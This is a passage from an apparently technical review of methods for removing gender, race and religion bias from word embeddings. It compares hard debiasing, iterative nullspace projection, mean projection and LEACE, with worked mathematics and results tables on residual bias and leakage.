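For word2vec, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 70.2% with the linear method and to between 71.5% and 72.0% with the three non-linear versions. For GloVe, it fell from 97.8% to 75.7% with the linear method and to about 75% with two of the non-linear versions. The third, which uses a Laplace kernel, left accuracy at 91.4%. The paper cautions that another non-linear method might do better.

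The classifier scored 70.2% after their flat method, against 88.88% after hard debiasing in Gonen and Goldberg's test, both on Google News vectors. They don't explain the gap. Unlike hard debiasing, their method removes the direction from every word, including "he" and "she", and skips the equalising step. But both methods subtract the component along the gender direction from neutral words, so the vectors they produce for those words should differ in little more than length. They also repeated the professions test and found a higher correlation than Gonen and Goldberg did (0.675 against 0.606), which rules out the idea that their method simply removed more gender.

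The test words are a more likely cause. Vargas and Cotterell don't mention excluding gendered words from the classifier test. Without the gender direction, "actor" and "actress" may be almost identical, so a classifier that learned one as male would mislabel the other. However, Gonen and Goldberg excluded only 188 words from the vocabulary that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. Even if a classifier got all of these wrong, its accuracy would fall by only about four points. A larger vocabulary, with thousands of capitalised names, could make more difference.

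The classifier may also differ. An RBF kernel has a width setting, and Vargas and Cotterell applied the kernel to corrected inner products without rescaling the vectors to length 1. A poorly chosen width lowers accuracy without removing any information, so a low score is poor evidence that the information has gone. Dawkins got 94.6% on GloVe, where Vargas and Cotterell got 75.7%, which also suggests that the gap comes from the test procedure.

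The two papers also seem to disagree on WEAT. In Vargas and Cotterell's results for word2vec, the effect size for career and family words fell only from 1.62 to 1.33, but the associations with maths and science were no longer significant. The original maths and science tests use words like "he" and "she", which differ mostly along the removed direction. Gonen and Goldberg replaced those words with names. If Vargas and Cotterell kept the original words, both results can be right.

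### Gender or topic?

Gonen and Goldberg chose most of their test words by each word's component along the direction that debiasing removes. The words at the two ends also differ in topic. The most female-leaning include "breastfeeding", "bra" and "mums", and the most male-leaning include "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery". Any good embedding should place "rookie" near "training camp", because both are about sport. Part of the 92.5% may therefore reflect topics in which men and women feature unequally, and that difference would remain even if no word had any gender of its own.

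*Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (2020) found similar groupings in an embedding. The words most associated with men formed twice as many clusters about careers as those most associated with women. The words most associated with women formed five times as many clusters about the arts, with words such as "knitting" and "crochet".

Some of the residual would appear whatever direction one removed. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The squared correlation between the removed component and the best linear prediction of it from what remains is

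$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{(g^\top \Sigma\, g)(g^\top \Sigma^{-1} g)}$$

The $R^2$ for linearly predicting a word's removed component from the rest of its vector is zero only if $g$ is one of the vocabulary's own principal axes. Suppose that words vary independently along two axes, with variances of 4 and 1, and that $g$ lies halfway between them. Then $g^\top \Sigma g$ is 2.5 and $g^\top \Sigma^{-1} g$ is 0.625, so $R^2 = 1 - 1/(2.5 \times 0.625) = 0.36$, a correlation of 0.6. If words are labeled by the removed component, the rest of the vector therefore partly predicts their labels, even though $g$ was arbitrary. The labels are easier still to predict when only words from the two ends of $g$ are tested.

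Real word vectors are uneven too. As noted earlier, differences between random words in the Google News vectors overlap about as much as random vectors in 120 dimensions, although the word vectors have 300. Gonen and Goldberg don't compare their results with those for a random direction, which would mean labeling words by their component along it, removing it, and running the same clustering and classification. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the 88.88% classification accuracy is specific to gender.

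A very small experiment gives some idea. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec on nothing but the text of *Metamorphosis*, which gave 1,312 words. After removal of the he–she direction, clustering accuracy fell from 99.4% to 88.9%, much as it had for Google News. Kenna takes this as a sign that small corpora show the same trends as large ones. But in Kafka's story "he" is usually Gregor Samsa and "she" is usually his sister or mother, so a word's gender component there probably depends mostly on the scenes in which it appears. If so, the test can report a large residual with little help from social stereotypes. (Adversarial debiasing, which retrains the embedding so that a second model can't predict the gender component, brought accuracy down to 66%.)

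Gonen and Goldberg's discussion contains a reply to the objection about topics. They call associations with words like "he" and "she", and the analogies built on them, "party tricks", and argue that discrimination is more likely to work through words that are only implicitly gendered. A résumé classifier trained on biased past decisions could learn to favour men from stereotypical cues, even if the résumés don't state gender. If "softball" counts against an applicant, the effect on her is the same whether the word carries gender or the topic correlates with it.

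This is a good argument against treating a debiased embedding as safe. But not every correlate should go, since an embedding that didn't distinguish breastfeeding from knee surgery would be useless. A high classifier score shows that the embedding contains cues that a biased system could exploit, but not that any system exploits them.

Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, tried to separate similarity due to gender from similarity due to other shared meaning. They count a word's neighbour as "illicit" only if β, the share of the two words' similarity that comes from the gender direction, exceeds a threshold. Two words that are similar mainly because both concern sport would not be illicit neighbours. Their method, RAN-Debias, pushes a word away from its illicit neighbours while keeping it near its original position. Because β depends on the same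 single direction, it misses any gender association that lies outside that direction.

### What happens in applications

Whether the residual matters is partly an empirical question. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) gave one of the first answers in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*. They trained networks to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies. For each occupation, they compared the shares of women and men whom the network classified correctly, then averaged the gaps. They also tested how accurately a linear classifier could predict a person's gender from the network's final layer.

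| Treatment of the word vectors | Occupation accuracy | Gender gap | Gender predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Direction removed from all words | 81.5% | 0.103 | not reported |
| Gendered pairs merged | 81.7% | 0.080 | not reported |
| Direction removed from all words, pairs merged | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

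Hard debiasing made the gap larger. Neutral words make up about 95% of a biography, and Prost and colleagues suggest that their gender components acted as noise that obscured the pronouns. Hard debiasing removes this noise and keeps the pronouns distinct.

More surprisingly, removing the direction from all words, pronouns included, also increased the gap. Prost and colleagues suspect that the projection doesn't fully deal with explicitly gendered words. In the Google News vectors, the part of "she" minus "he" that lies outside the gender direction has about 11% of the difference's squared length, or a third of its length, and a network can learn to amplify it. Only deleting gendered words from the text, or giving each gendered pair a single shared vector, brought the gap below its original level. Prost and colleagues report no error ranges, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the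 results provide no evidence that projecting out one direction is enough by itself.

In the biographies dataset, always guessing the more common gender in a person's occupation would be right 63% of the time. The accuracy in the table's last row is only slightly higher, at 66%. Most of the gender information that remained there could therefore be the link between jobs and gender, which a network can't lose while it still identifies jobs correctly.

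Dawkins tested for harm from implicit associations using sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". The software has to identify whom "they" refers to. The latent gap is how much more often the software is right when the answer fits a stereotype (the nurse is beautiful) than when it goes against one (the doctor is beautiful). The explicit gap is the corresponding difference for sentences with "he" or "she".

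| GloVe vectors | Clustering accuracy | Curved classifier | Explicit gap | Latent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 100% | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| Hard-debiased | 79.0% | 94.6% | 7.4 | 14.3 |
| GN-GloVe | 85.3% | 99.4% | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| RAN-Debias | 80.4% | 96.0% | 19.6 | 10.2 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 57.1% | 74.8% | 10.0 | 22.4 |

Hard debiasing cut the explicit gap by three quarters but the latent gap by less than a fifth, as Gonen and Goldberg's argument predicts. Similarly, in the vectors, stereotypically female adjectives such as "lovely" lost all association on average with words like "she", but their association with stereotypically female occupations fell only from 0.064 to 0.047.

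The last row fits their argument less well. Iterative nullspace projection, which removes many directions, made gender the hardest to recover but produced the largest latent gap. The software also used contextual vectors that Dawkins left unchanged, and it may have picked up the associations from them. It is also hard to explain why training on gender-swapped text reduced the latent gap to 6.4 with the original vectors but raised it to 27.0 with the hard-debiased ones. Dawkins concludes that the motivation for removing the residual is "currently unknown".

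*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) gives a reason to look beyond one direction in another application, software that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Such software tends to accept that "person" implies "man" but not that "person" implies "woman". None of the debiased embeddings then available fixed this. Adding a new method that shrinks components along several dimensions gave the lowest error.

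### Do geometric scores predict bias in use?

Most papers on debiasing report scores such as WEAT and assume that lower scores mean fairer software. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this by raising and lowering the bias of embeddings and training hundreds of models on them. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, but only for word2vec. It had no consistent relationship with bias in hate-speech detection in English or Spanish. They left out hard debiasing because, given Gonen and Goldberg's results, they expected it to change WEAT without changing the software's behaviour. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

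Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the earlier study's measures were mismatched, since it had compared, for example, associations with school subjects to bias about occupations. Katô and Miyao took the WEAT word lists from the application's own test data and compared 45 embeddings for each algorithm. For pronouns, the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.91 with these matched lists, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists. For hate speech, it stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with matched lists.

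The high correlations partly reflect the design. Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings using expanded versions of the same lists, which moved the words the pronoun test depends on, so we would expect both measures to change. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in the software's F-score. A matched WEAT score can therefore help to compare embeddings, but a score of zero doesn't mean that software using them is unbiased.

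Research on newer language models is also divided. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and notes that the early negative results came mainly from static embeddings and tasks unlike the decisions language models now make. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applies the same measures to a pre-trained model and to the tasks it performs, and finds that bias can carry over from the model to the tasks. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a measure computed on a model's internal representations indicated debiasing more faithfully than WEAT did. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' advice to test the application directly still holds, because these measures are only proxies for how the software treats people.

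## Finding directions with classifiers, and what their number means

Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier to recover gender from debiased word vectors. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used classifiers to do the debiasing. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a classifier, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats the process with a new classifier on what is left. They ran it for 35 rounds on word embeddings and concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions, though later work achieved much the same result by removing only one direction.

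### How INLP works

INLP needs vectors labelled with the attribute, but not pairs. A linear classifier for two groups computes $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts one group if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. It therefore uses only the component of $x$ along its weight vector $w$. The vectors orthogonal to $w$ form its nullspace, and projecting everything onto the nullspace makes the classifier useless. The procedure is:

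1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along $w$, so that $x$ becomes $x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\, w$.
3. Train a new classifier on the resulting vectors and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common group.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that each new weight vector is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the result is an ordinary projection removal, without the problem that Schmidt's two overlapping directions had. With two groups, each round removes one direction. A classifier for $k > 2$ groups has a weight vector for each group, so one round can remove up to $k$ directions.

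The goal is linear guardedness, the state in which no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

### Thirty-five rounds on GloVe

For the main test, Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words in a set of GloVe embeddings. They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" along the he–she direction as male, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female, and 7,500 words with little component along that direction as neutral. In each round, they trained a support vector machine to tell the three classes apart.

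Before INLP, a linear classifier separated male from female words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Clustering no longer sorted the words by gender, but the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

INLP might have succeeded only because it removed more directions than earlier methods. To check, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten rounds of INLP with removing the ten directions defined by the differences between the word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen. A linear classifier predicted gender with 54.4% accuracy after ten rounds of INLP and 80.7% after removing the hand-picked directions. They concluded that embeddings encode gender in many subtle ways that people would not think of.

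The two methods may have removed different numbers of directions. If the experiment used the same three-class classifier as the main test, each of the ten rounds could have removed up to three directions, for a total of up to thirty rather than ten. Still, the result is good evidence that removing directions learned from thousands of words stops a classifier better than removing directions learned from ten pairs.

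The number of directions INLP removes is much weaker evidence about how many directions gender has. Words in this test count as male or female based on their component along "he" minus "she", so a single direction defines the labels. The other directions INLP removes happen to correlate with that one. The phrase "dozens to hundreds" also draws on an experiment with online biographies, where the number of classifiers was a setting of the procedure (100, 150 or 300, depending on the type of vector).

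### Why one direction is enough to stop a linear classifier

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that vectors are linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same average vector. With two groups, removing one direction is enough to equalise the averages.

In outline, suppose the groups $z = 0$ and $z = 1$ have averages $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and let $L$ be any convex loss, such as the log loss that logistic regression minimises. Convexity means that the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction (Jensen's inequality). For a linear predictor, that average prediction is the prediction for the average vector. So

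$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w \cdot x + b,\; z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(w \cdot \mu_z + b,\; z)\big]$$

If $\mu_0 = \mu_1$, then $w \cdot \mu_z + b$ is the same number for both groups, so the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, and no choice of $w$ can make it lower than the loss of the best constant guess.

Conversely, if the averages differ, the classifier can achieve a lower log loss than the best constant guess. At that guess, $w = 0$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is $p(1-p)(\mu_0 - \mu_1)$, where $p$ is the share of vectors in group 1. This gradient isn't zero, so a small step in the direction $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss.

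Let $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ be the difference between the two groups' averages. Mean projection subtracts every vector's component along $\Delta$, which makes the averages equal. Removing this one direction is therefore enough to guard the attribute, whatever the shape of the groups.

The theorem concerns loss, however, whereas *Null It Out*, the paper that introduced INLP, defined guardedness by accuracy. Even when no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction, one may still be accurate. Suppose that all women have the value 0 on some axis, while 90% of men have the value 1 and 10% have −9. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies all the women and 90% of the men correctly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) constructed groups in $d$ dimensions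 for which removing any single direction leaves a linear classifier that misclassifies only about one in $d$ members of the smaller group. Such data are contrived, but they rule out a general guarantee about accuracy.

The averages are also estimates. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, simulated vectors with 1,024 entries in which only one entry determined the label. They estimated the mean difference from one sample, removed it from another, and trained a new classifier on that second sample. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The AUROC was 0.881 when they estimated the mean difference from 100 vectors and 0.572 when they used 8,000. A classifier that still works after one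 removal may therefore be relying on error in the estimated direction rather than on a second gender direction.

### LEACE

Mean projection can move vectors further than necessary. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, guards the attribute with the smallest average squared change that any linear map plus a constant can achieve. Its formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \bar{x})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix $W$ "whitens" the data, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and $W^{+}$ undoes this. $P$ projects onto the part of the whitened space that correlates with the attribute. With two groups and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

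$$r(x) = x - \frac{(x - \bar{x}) \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\Delta}{\Delta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\; \Delta$$

Like mean projection, LEACE moves every vector along $\Delta$. How far it moves a vector depends on the vector's component along $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, the direction linear regression would use to predict the attribute, rather than on the component along $\Delta$ that mean projection uses.

Belrose and colleagues compared how LEACE and INLP remove information about 18 part-of-speech groups from BERT's activations. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, 18 per round, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the most that the differences between 18 group averages can span.

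### One mean projection against 35 rounds

A year before the theorem appeared, Haghighatkhah and colleagues had repeated the GloVe experiments with mean projection. One projection brought linear accuracy down to 50.6%. INLP needed 14 rounds to get there. (When they included neutral words as a third class, they removed two mean differences and got 34.2%, where chance is 33.3%. INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%.)

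| | Original | Mean projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy, male or female | 100% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Neural network accuracy | not reported | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| Changed neighbours of 40 random words, out of 120 | – | 8 | 43 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| Bias shared with neighbours, professions | 0.852 | 0.745 | 0.734 |

INLP is slow because a support vector machine maximizes the gap between the groups, so the words near the boundary determine $w$ and the bulk of each group has little influence. Removing $w$ can leave the two groups' averages well apart, and the next classifier uses that difference.

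INLP looks better on one measure, agreement with human similarity ratings. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that this is because people ignore a gender component that the embeddings contain. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by following one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, repeated 500 times. The average agreement was 0.478, and INLP's 0.489 was within the 95% range. Even 35 random projections with no gender removal raised agreement to 0.447, so most of the improvement comes from having fewer dimensions.

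On the three WEAT tests, one mean projection gave scores of 0.173, 0.191 and 0.110, and 35 rounds of INLP gave 0.008, 0.084 and −0.310. Random projections after the mean projection again had an effect similar to INLP's, but random projections alone tended to raise the scores slightly. Lowering the scores therefore required removing gender, but the later rounds of INLP had no more effect than random projections.

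Hard debiasing left a residual because it removed the wrong direction, he–she, rather than too few directions. Dawkins's linear classifier still reached 92.5% on hard-debiased GloVe vectors. After mean projection, which also removes one direction, a linear classifier does no better than chance, though on a different set of words. When researchers label words by their component along a direction $g$, the averages of the two groups typically differ along $\Sigma g$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the word vectors.

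In the earlier example, words vary along two axes with variances of 4 and 1, and $g$ lies halfway between the axes. Removing $g$ left a correlation of 0.6 with the labels' underlying component, $x_1 + x_2$. Here $\Sigma g$ points along $(4, 1)$. Removing that direction leaves only the coordinate $x_1 - 4x_2$, whose covariance with $x_1 + x_2$ is $4 - 4 = 0$. Of the two directions, only $(4, 1)$ removes all the linear information about the labels.

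### A second round when there is only one thing to remove

In August 2026, Jin and colleagues showed with a very small example that INLP's count can be wrong even with unlimited data. Let $S$ and $N$ be independent bell-shaped variables with variance 1. The label is the sign of $S$, and $N$ is noise. The classifier sees the two features

$$x = (S + N,\; N)$$

By itself, the second feature contains no information about the label, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise, since $(S+N) - N = S$. Linear regression therefore gives the weights $(1, -1)$, up to scale.

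Now remove that direction. The inner product of $x$ with $(1, -1)$ is $S$, and the squared length of $(1, -1)$ is 2, so

$$x - \tfrac{S}{2}\,(1, -1) = \left(\tfrac{S}{2} + N,\; \tfrac{S}{2} + N\right)$$

Both features still contain a trace of $S$. A new classifier can use it to guess the label correctly about 65% of the time, so INLP runs a second round, removes the direction $(1, 1)$, and leaves nothing. The noise is gone too, and in a real embedding that noise might be all the other information that makes the vectors useful.

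The mean difference, by contrast, lies along $(1, 0)$, because $N$ averages zero in both groups and only the first feature's average differs. Removing that direction leaves $(0, N)$, which contains no information about the label, linear or otherwise. LEACE gives $(N, N)$, which is also free of $S$, and its average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for removing the mean difference.

The example works because the best direction for detecting $S$ differs from the direction in which $S$ moves the vectors. Training sets a classifier's weights partly to cancel noise. If the noise is correlated across features, as it is in any real embedding, cancelling it tilts the weights away from the mean difference. At least for linear regression, whitening the data first makes the two directions the same, which is why LEACE needs only one direction.

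With the features $(S, N)$, the weights would have been $(1, 0)$ and INLP would have stopped after one round. Yet $(S, N)$ and $(S+N, N)$ can be converted into each other, and every linear classifier on one has an exact equivalent on the other. Jin and colleagues' theorem covers the more general features $(S + aN,\, N)$. INLP finds one direction when $a = 0$ and two for every other $a$, although one direction is always enough to predict the label and removing one is always enough to guard it. The result holds for least-squares regression with or without a finite ridge penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The weights are proportional to $(1 + \lambda, -a)$ and the mean difference is always along $(1, 0)$, so they line up only when $a = 0$.

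Real procedures stop when a classifier performs badly enough, so a theorem about exact zeros might not matter in practice. Jin and colleagues therefore also ran a finite experiment, using a stopping rule from a study of video models. The target was an angle, recorded as a sine and a cosine, so $S$ and $N$ had two entries each and the vectors had four. A round counted if a newly trained linear model explained at least 10% of the variance on held-out data, with an average error of at most 80 degrees. With 4,000 examples and $a = 0$, all 20 runs stopped after one round. When $a$ was 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 2, all 20 runs at each value continued to at least a second round.

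At $a = 0.25$ all 20 runs stopped after one round. This matches the theory, because the remaining trace explains only about 5% of the variance, which is below the threshold. At $a = 1$ the runs averaged 5.75 rounds, and two reached the limit of eight without stopping. Each round removes two directions from vectors that have only four entries, so the rounds must overlap. They can do so because this version of the procedure doesn't force new directions to be orthogonal to old ones. Small samples also led to extra rounds. With 500 examples, 9 of the 20 runs accepted a second round even at $a = 0$.

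In another test, the target depended on two directions in an eight-dimensional space. The procedure found two directions when the coordinates were only rotated. When they were stretched, it found eight in all 50 trials at each of four strengths of stretching, and so deleted the whole space.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds depends on the coordinates and the procedure, including the loss, penalty, sample and stopping rule, and isn't a dimension of the concept itself. An embedding's coordinates are arguably not arbitrary, because software compares the vectors by cosine, which changes when the coordinates are stretched. Jin and colleagues accept that studying the geometry of one particular embedding is legitimate, provided that the claim is limited to that embedding. The evidence that INLP overcounted on GloVe comes from the comparison with mean projection, not from their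 experiments, which don't involve gender or word vectors.

### Three answers to "how many"

Papers use "the number of gender directions" to mean at least three different quantities: how many dimensions the paired differences spread over, how many rounds INLP runs before a classifier fails, and the fewest directions that must be removed to guard the attribute. These quantities differ in the same small example.

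Pair each vector that has a positive $S$ with a counterpart whose $S$ has the opposite sign. If $N$ is the same on both sides, the paired differences all lie along $(1, 0)$. But suppose the counterpart has its own independent noise, as when two first names differ in more than gender. The paired difference is then $(2|S| + M,\; M)$, where $M$ is the difference in noise and has variance 2. The average of $d\,d^\top$ is

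$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues, 6.83 and 1.17, give shares of 85% and 15%.

| | Same noise in both | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the paired differences | One direction, 100% | Two directions, 85% and 15% |
| Rounds of INLP with linear regression | 2 | 2 |
| Fewest directions that guard the label | 1 | 1 |

With independent noise, the top singular vector is about $(0.92, 0.38)$, 22.5 degrees away from the mean difference. After removing it, a classifier is still right about 70% of the time, whereas removing the mean difference reduces accuracy to chance. More pairs won't help, because this is the singular vector for infinitely many pairs.

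The gap arises because $D^\top D$ combines the average difference $\bar d$ with the scatter around it. In the example, the noise $M$ enters both features equally, so it adds scatter along $(1, 1)$, which pulls the top singular vector away from $\bar d$. The top singular vector points along $\bar d$ only if $\bar d$ is one of the scatter's principal axes (or there is no scatter) and the differences have their largest sum of squared projections along it. The mean difference is the right choice for stopping a linear classifier, though a researcher who wants counterparts to end up close together should still use the SVD.

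Any two groups with different averages, such as words for animals and words for tools, have a guarding rank of one, so that rank is not evidence that gender is simple. The spectrum of paired differences is more informative about gender itself, because it depends on whether switching gender moves different words in the same way, but it also changes when the coordinates are stretched. INLP's count mostly reflects how its classifiers happen to work through the correlations in the data.

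### What a nonlinear classifier can recover

Suppose women's vectors cluster at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and men's at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both averages are zero, so there is no mean difference to remove and the data are already linearly guarded. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

It is harder to say how much nonlinear information real vectors keep. Ravfogel and colleagues mention in a footnote that a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the kind that Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance after INLP. Dawkins got 74.8% accuracy with the same kind of classifier. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) reused Ravfogel and colleagues' word lists and reported 94.4% after INLP and 92.5% after RLACE, a method that chooses its directions by training against an adversarial classifier. An RBF classifier's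 accuracy depends on its settings, and these probably explain the differences better than the vectors do, so the highest figure is the one that matters for safety.

Iskander and colleagues' own method trains neural networks instead of linear classifiers and moves each vector to the network's curved boundary. This lowered the RBF classifier's accuracy to 69.9%, a large improvement but still well above chance.

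Even a linear classifier can reintroduce the attribute if it has several labels. In the four-cluster example, a linear classifier with one output for each cluster can identify the cluster, which reveals the gender. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, proved that this leak can be almost complete with several labels. They also proved that it can't happen with only two labels, under the simplifying assumption that the models express their confidence with just two fixed probabilities. The two-label proof doesn't apply to software that assigns people to one of 28 occupations.

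### Leakage within subgroups

Linear guardedness is a statement about averages over everyone. Consider vectors with one remaining coordinate, and suppose that 75% of the women are nurses and 25% are surgeons, with the shares reversed for men:

| | Nurses | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Men | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The average for women is $0.75 \times 0.5 - 0.25 \times 1.5 = 0$, and for men it is $0.25 \times 1.5 - 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0$. Because the averages are equal, gender is linearly guarded, but software that ranked nurses by this coordinate would still put every male nurse ahead of every female nurse.

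He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study from November 2026, call this conditional leakage and proved that it is often unavoidable. Let the task have two classes, 0 and 1, and let $q$ be the share of people in class 1. In class $w$, let $c_w$ be the covariance between the vectors and the attribute, $\rho_w$ the share of people with the attribute, and $m_w$ the average vector. Then

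$$\operatorname{Cov}(x, z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If the attribute is more common in one class than the other, and the classes' mean vectors still differ, the last term isn't zero. The terms in $c_0$ and $c_1$ must cancel it, so at least one of them is nonzero and the attribute stays linearly detectable within that class.

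They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. Much of the remaining signal was nonlinear, since a linear attacker reached 0.606.

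Part of the linear leakage came from applying LEACE to images other than those used to fit it. When He and colleagues fitted it to the same vectors that were under attack, the linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. The remaining leakage is small, but according to the theorem it must exist.

Their alternative to LEACE equalises the averages within each class of the task. It restored the lung detector to 0.865 but left overall leakage at 0.767, about the same as with LEACE, so it improved usefulness more than privacy. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most only weakly associated, its advantage over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

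Guarding within classes can also require removing more directions. Each class has its own mean difference, and these may point in different directions, so the method removes up to two directions for two classes and could remove up to 28 for the 28 occupations in the biographies experiment. In that experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a separate mean projection for every occupation. Some of the "hundreds" of directions may therefore reflect this stricter requirement. The requirement still matters in practice, because Belrose and colleagues found that equalising only the overall averages was fragile. On BERT's vectors for the same biographies, LEACE cut the gender gap in correctly identified occupations from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the occupation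 classifier to the erased vectors.

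## When several directions are expected

Two groups have only one mean difference, so removing one direction can make their averages equal. Race, religion and nationality divide people into more than two groups, so removing one direction is usually not enough, even with unlimited data. One direction can also be too few when a single label, such as gender, covers several properties that shift the vectors in different ways.

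### Three groups form a triangle

Suppose the average vectors for words about Christians, Jews and Muslims lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). Removing the first axis brings the Christian and Jewish averages together but leaves the Muslim average 0.87 away from both. Removing the second axis leaves the Christian and Jewish averages 1 apart. Removing any other single direction still leaves at least two averages 0.87 or more apart, because the triangle is at least 0.87 wide from every angle. Only removing the whole plane makes all three averages equal.

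The SVD can't choose between directions here either. The three differences are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87), so

$$D^\top D = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and every direction in the plane accounts for 50% of the total. With real data, noise would decide which one comes first.

For $K$ groups, subtracting one group's average from each of the others gives $K-1$ differences, which span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Linear guardedness requires all the averages to be equal, so the number of directions to remove is the dimension of that span. For example, if the averages for young, middle-aged and old people lay along a line, removing one direction instead of two would be enough.

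Categories with no natural order tend to spread across more directions. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), the internal states of networks trained to sort artificial phrases into $N$ classes formed roughly a regular simplex, the equivalent of an equilateral triangle in $N-1$ dimensions. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes later work that found similar shapes for categories in language models. But learning word vectors from text doesn't push religions apart the way training a classifier pushes classes apart, so the dimension has to be measured for each attribute.

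Including extra directions in the bias subspace to be safe can make debiasing worse. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reports that shrinking the race subspace in language models improved debiasing, because a smaller subspace interfered less with everything else.

### Race and religion in word embeddings

In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019), Manzini, Lim and colleagues extended hard debiasing to three racial groups and three religions. They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences from American Reddit users. Each defining set contains one word per group instead of a pair, and the rest of the procedure is the same as for gender.

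"Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police" measured bias with a new score, the mean average cosine similarity (MAC). Despite its name, MAC averages cosine distances, $1 - \cos$, between words for the groups and stereotyped words such as "violent". The paper treats a score of 1 as ideal. Hard debiasing raised the score from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. The paper recommends choosing the rank of the bias subspace by inspecting the eigenvalues or setting a threshold, but doesn't state which rank produced these scores.

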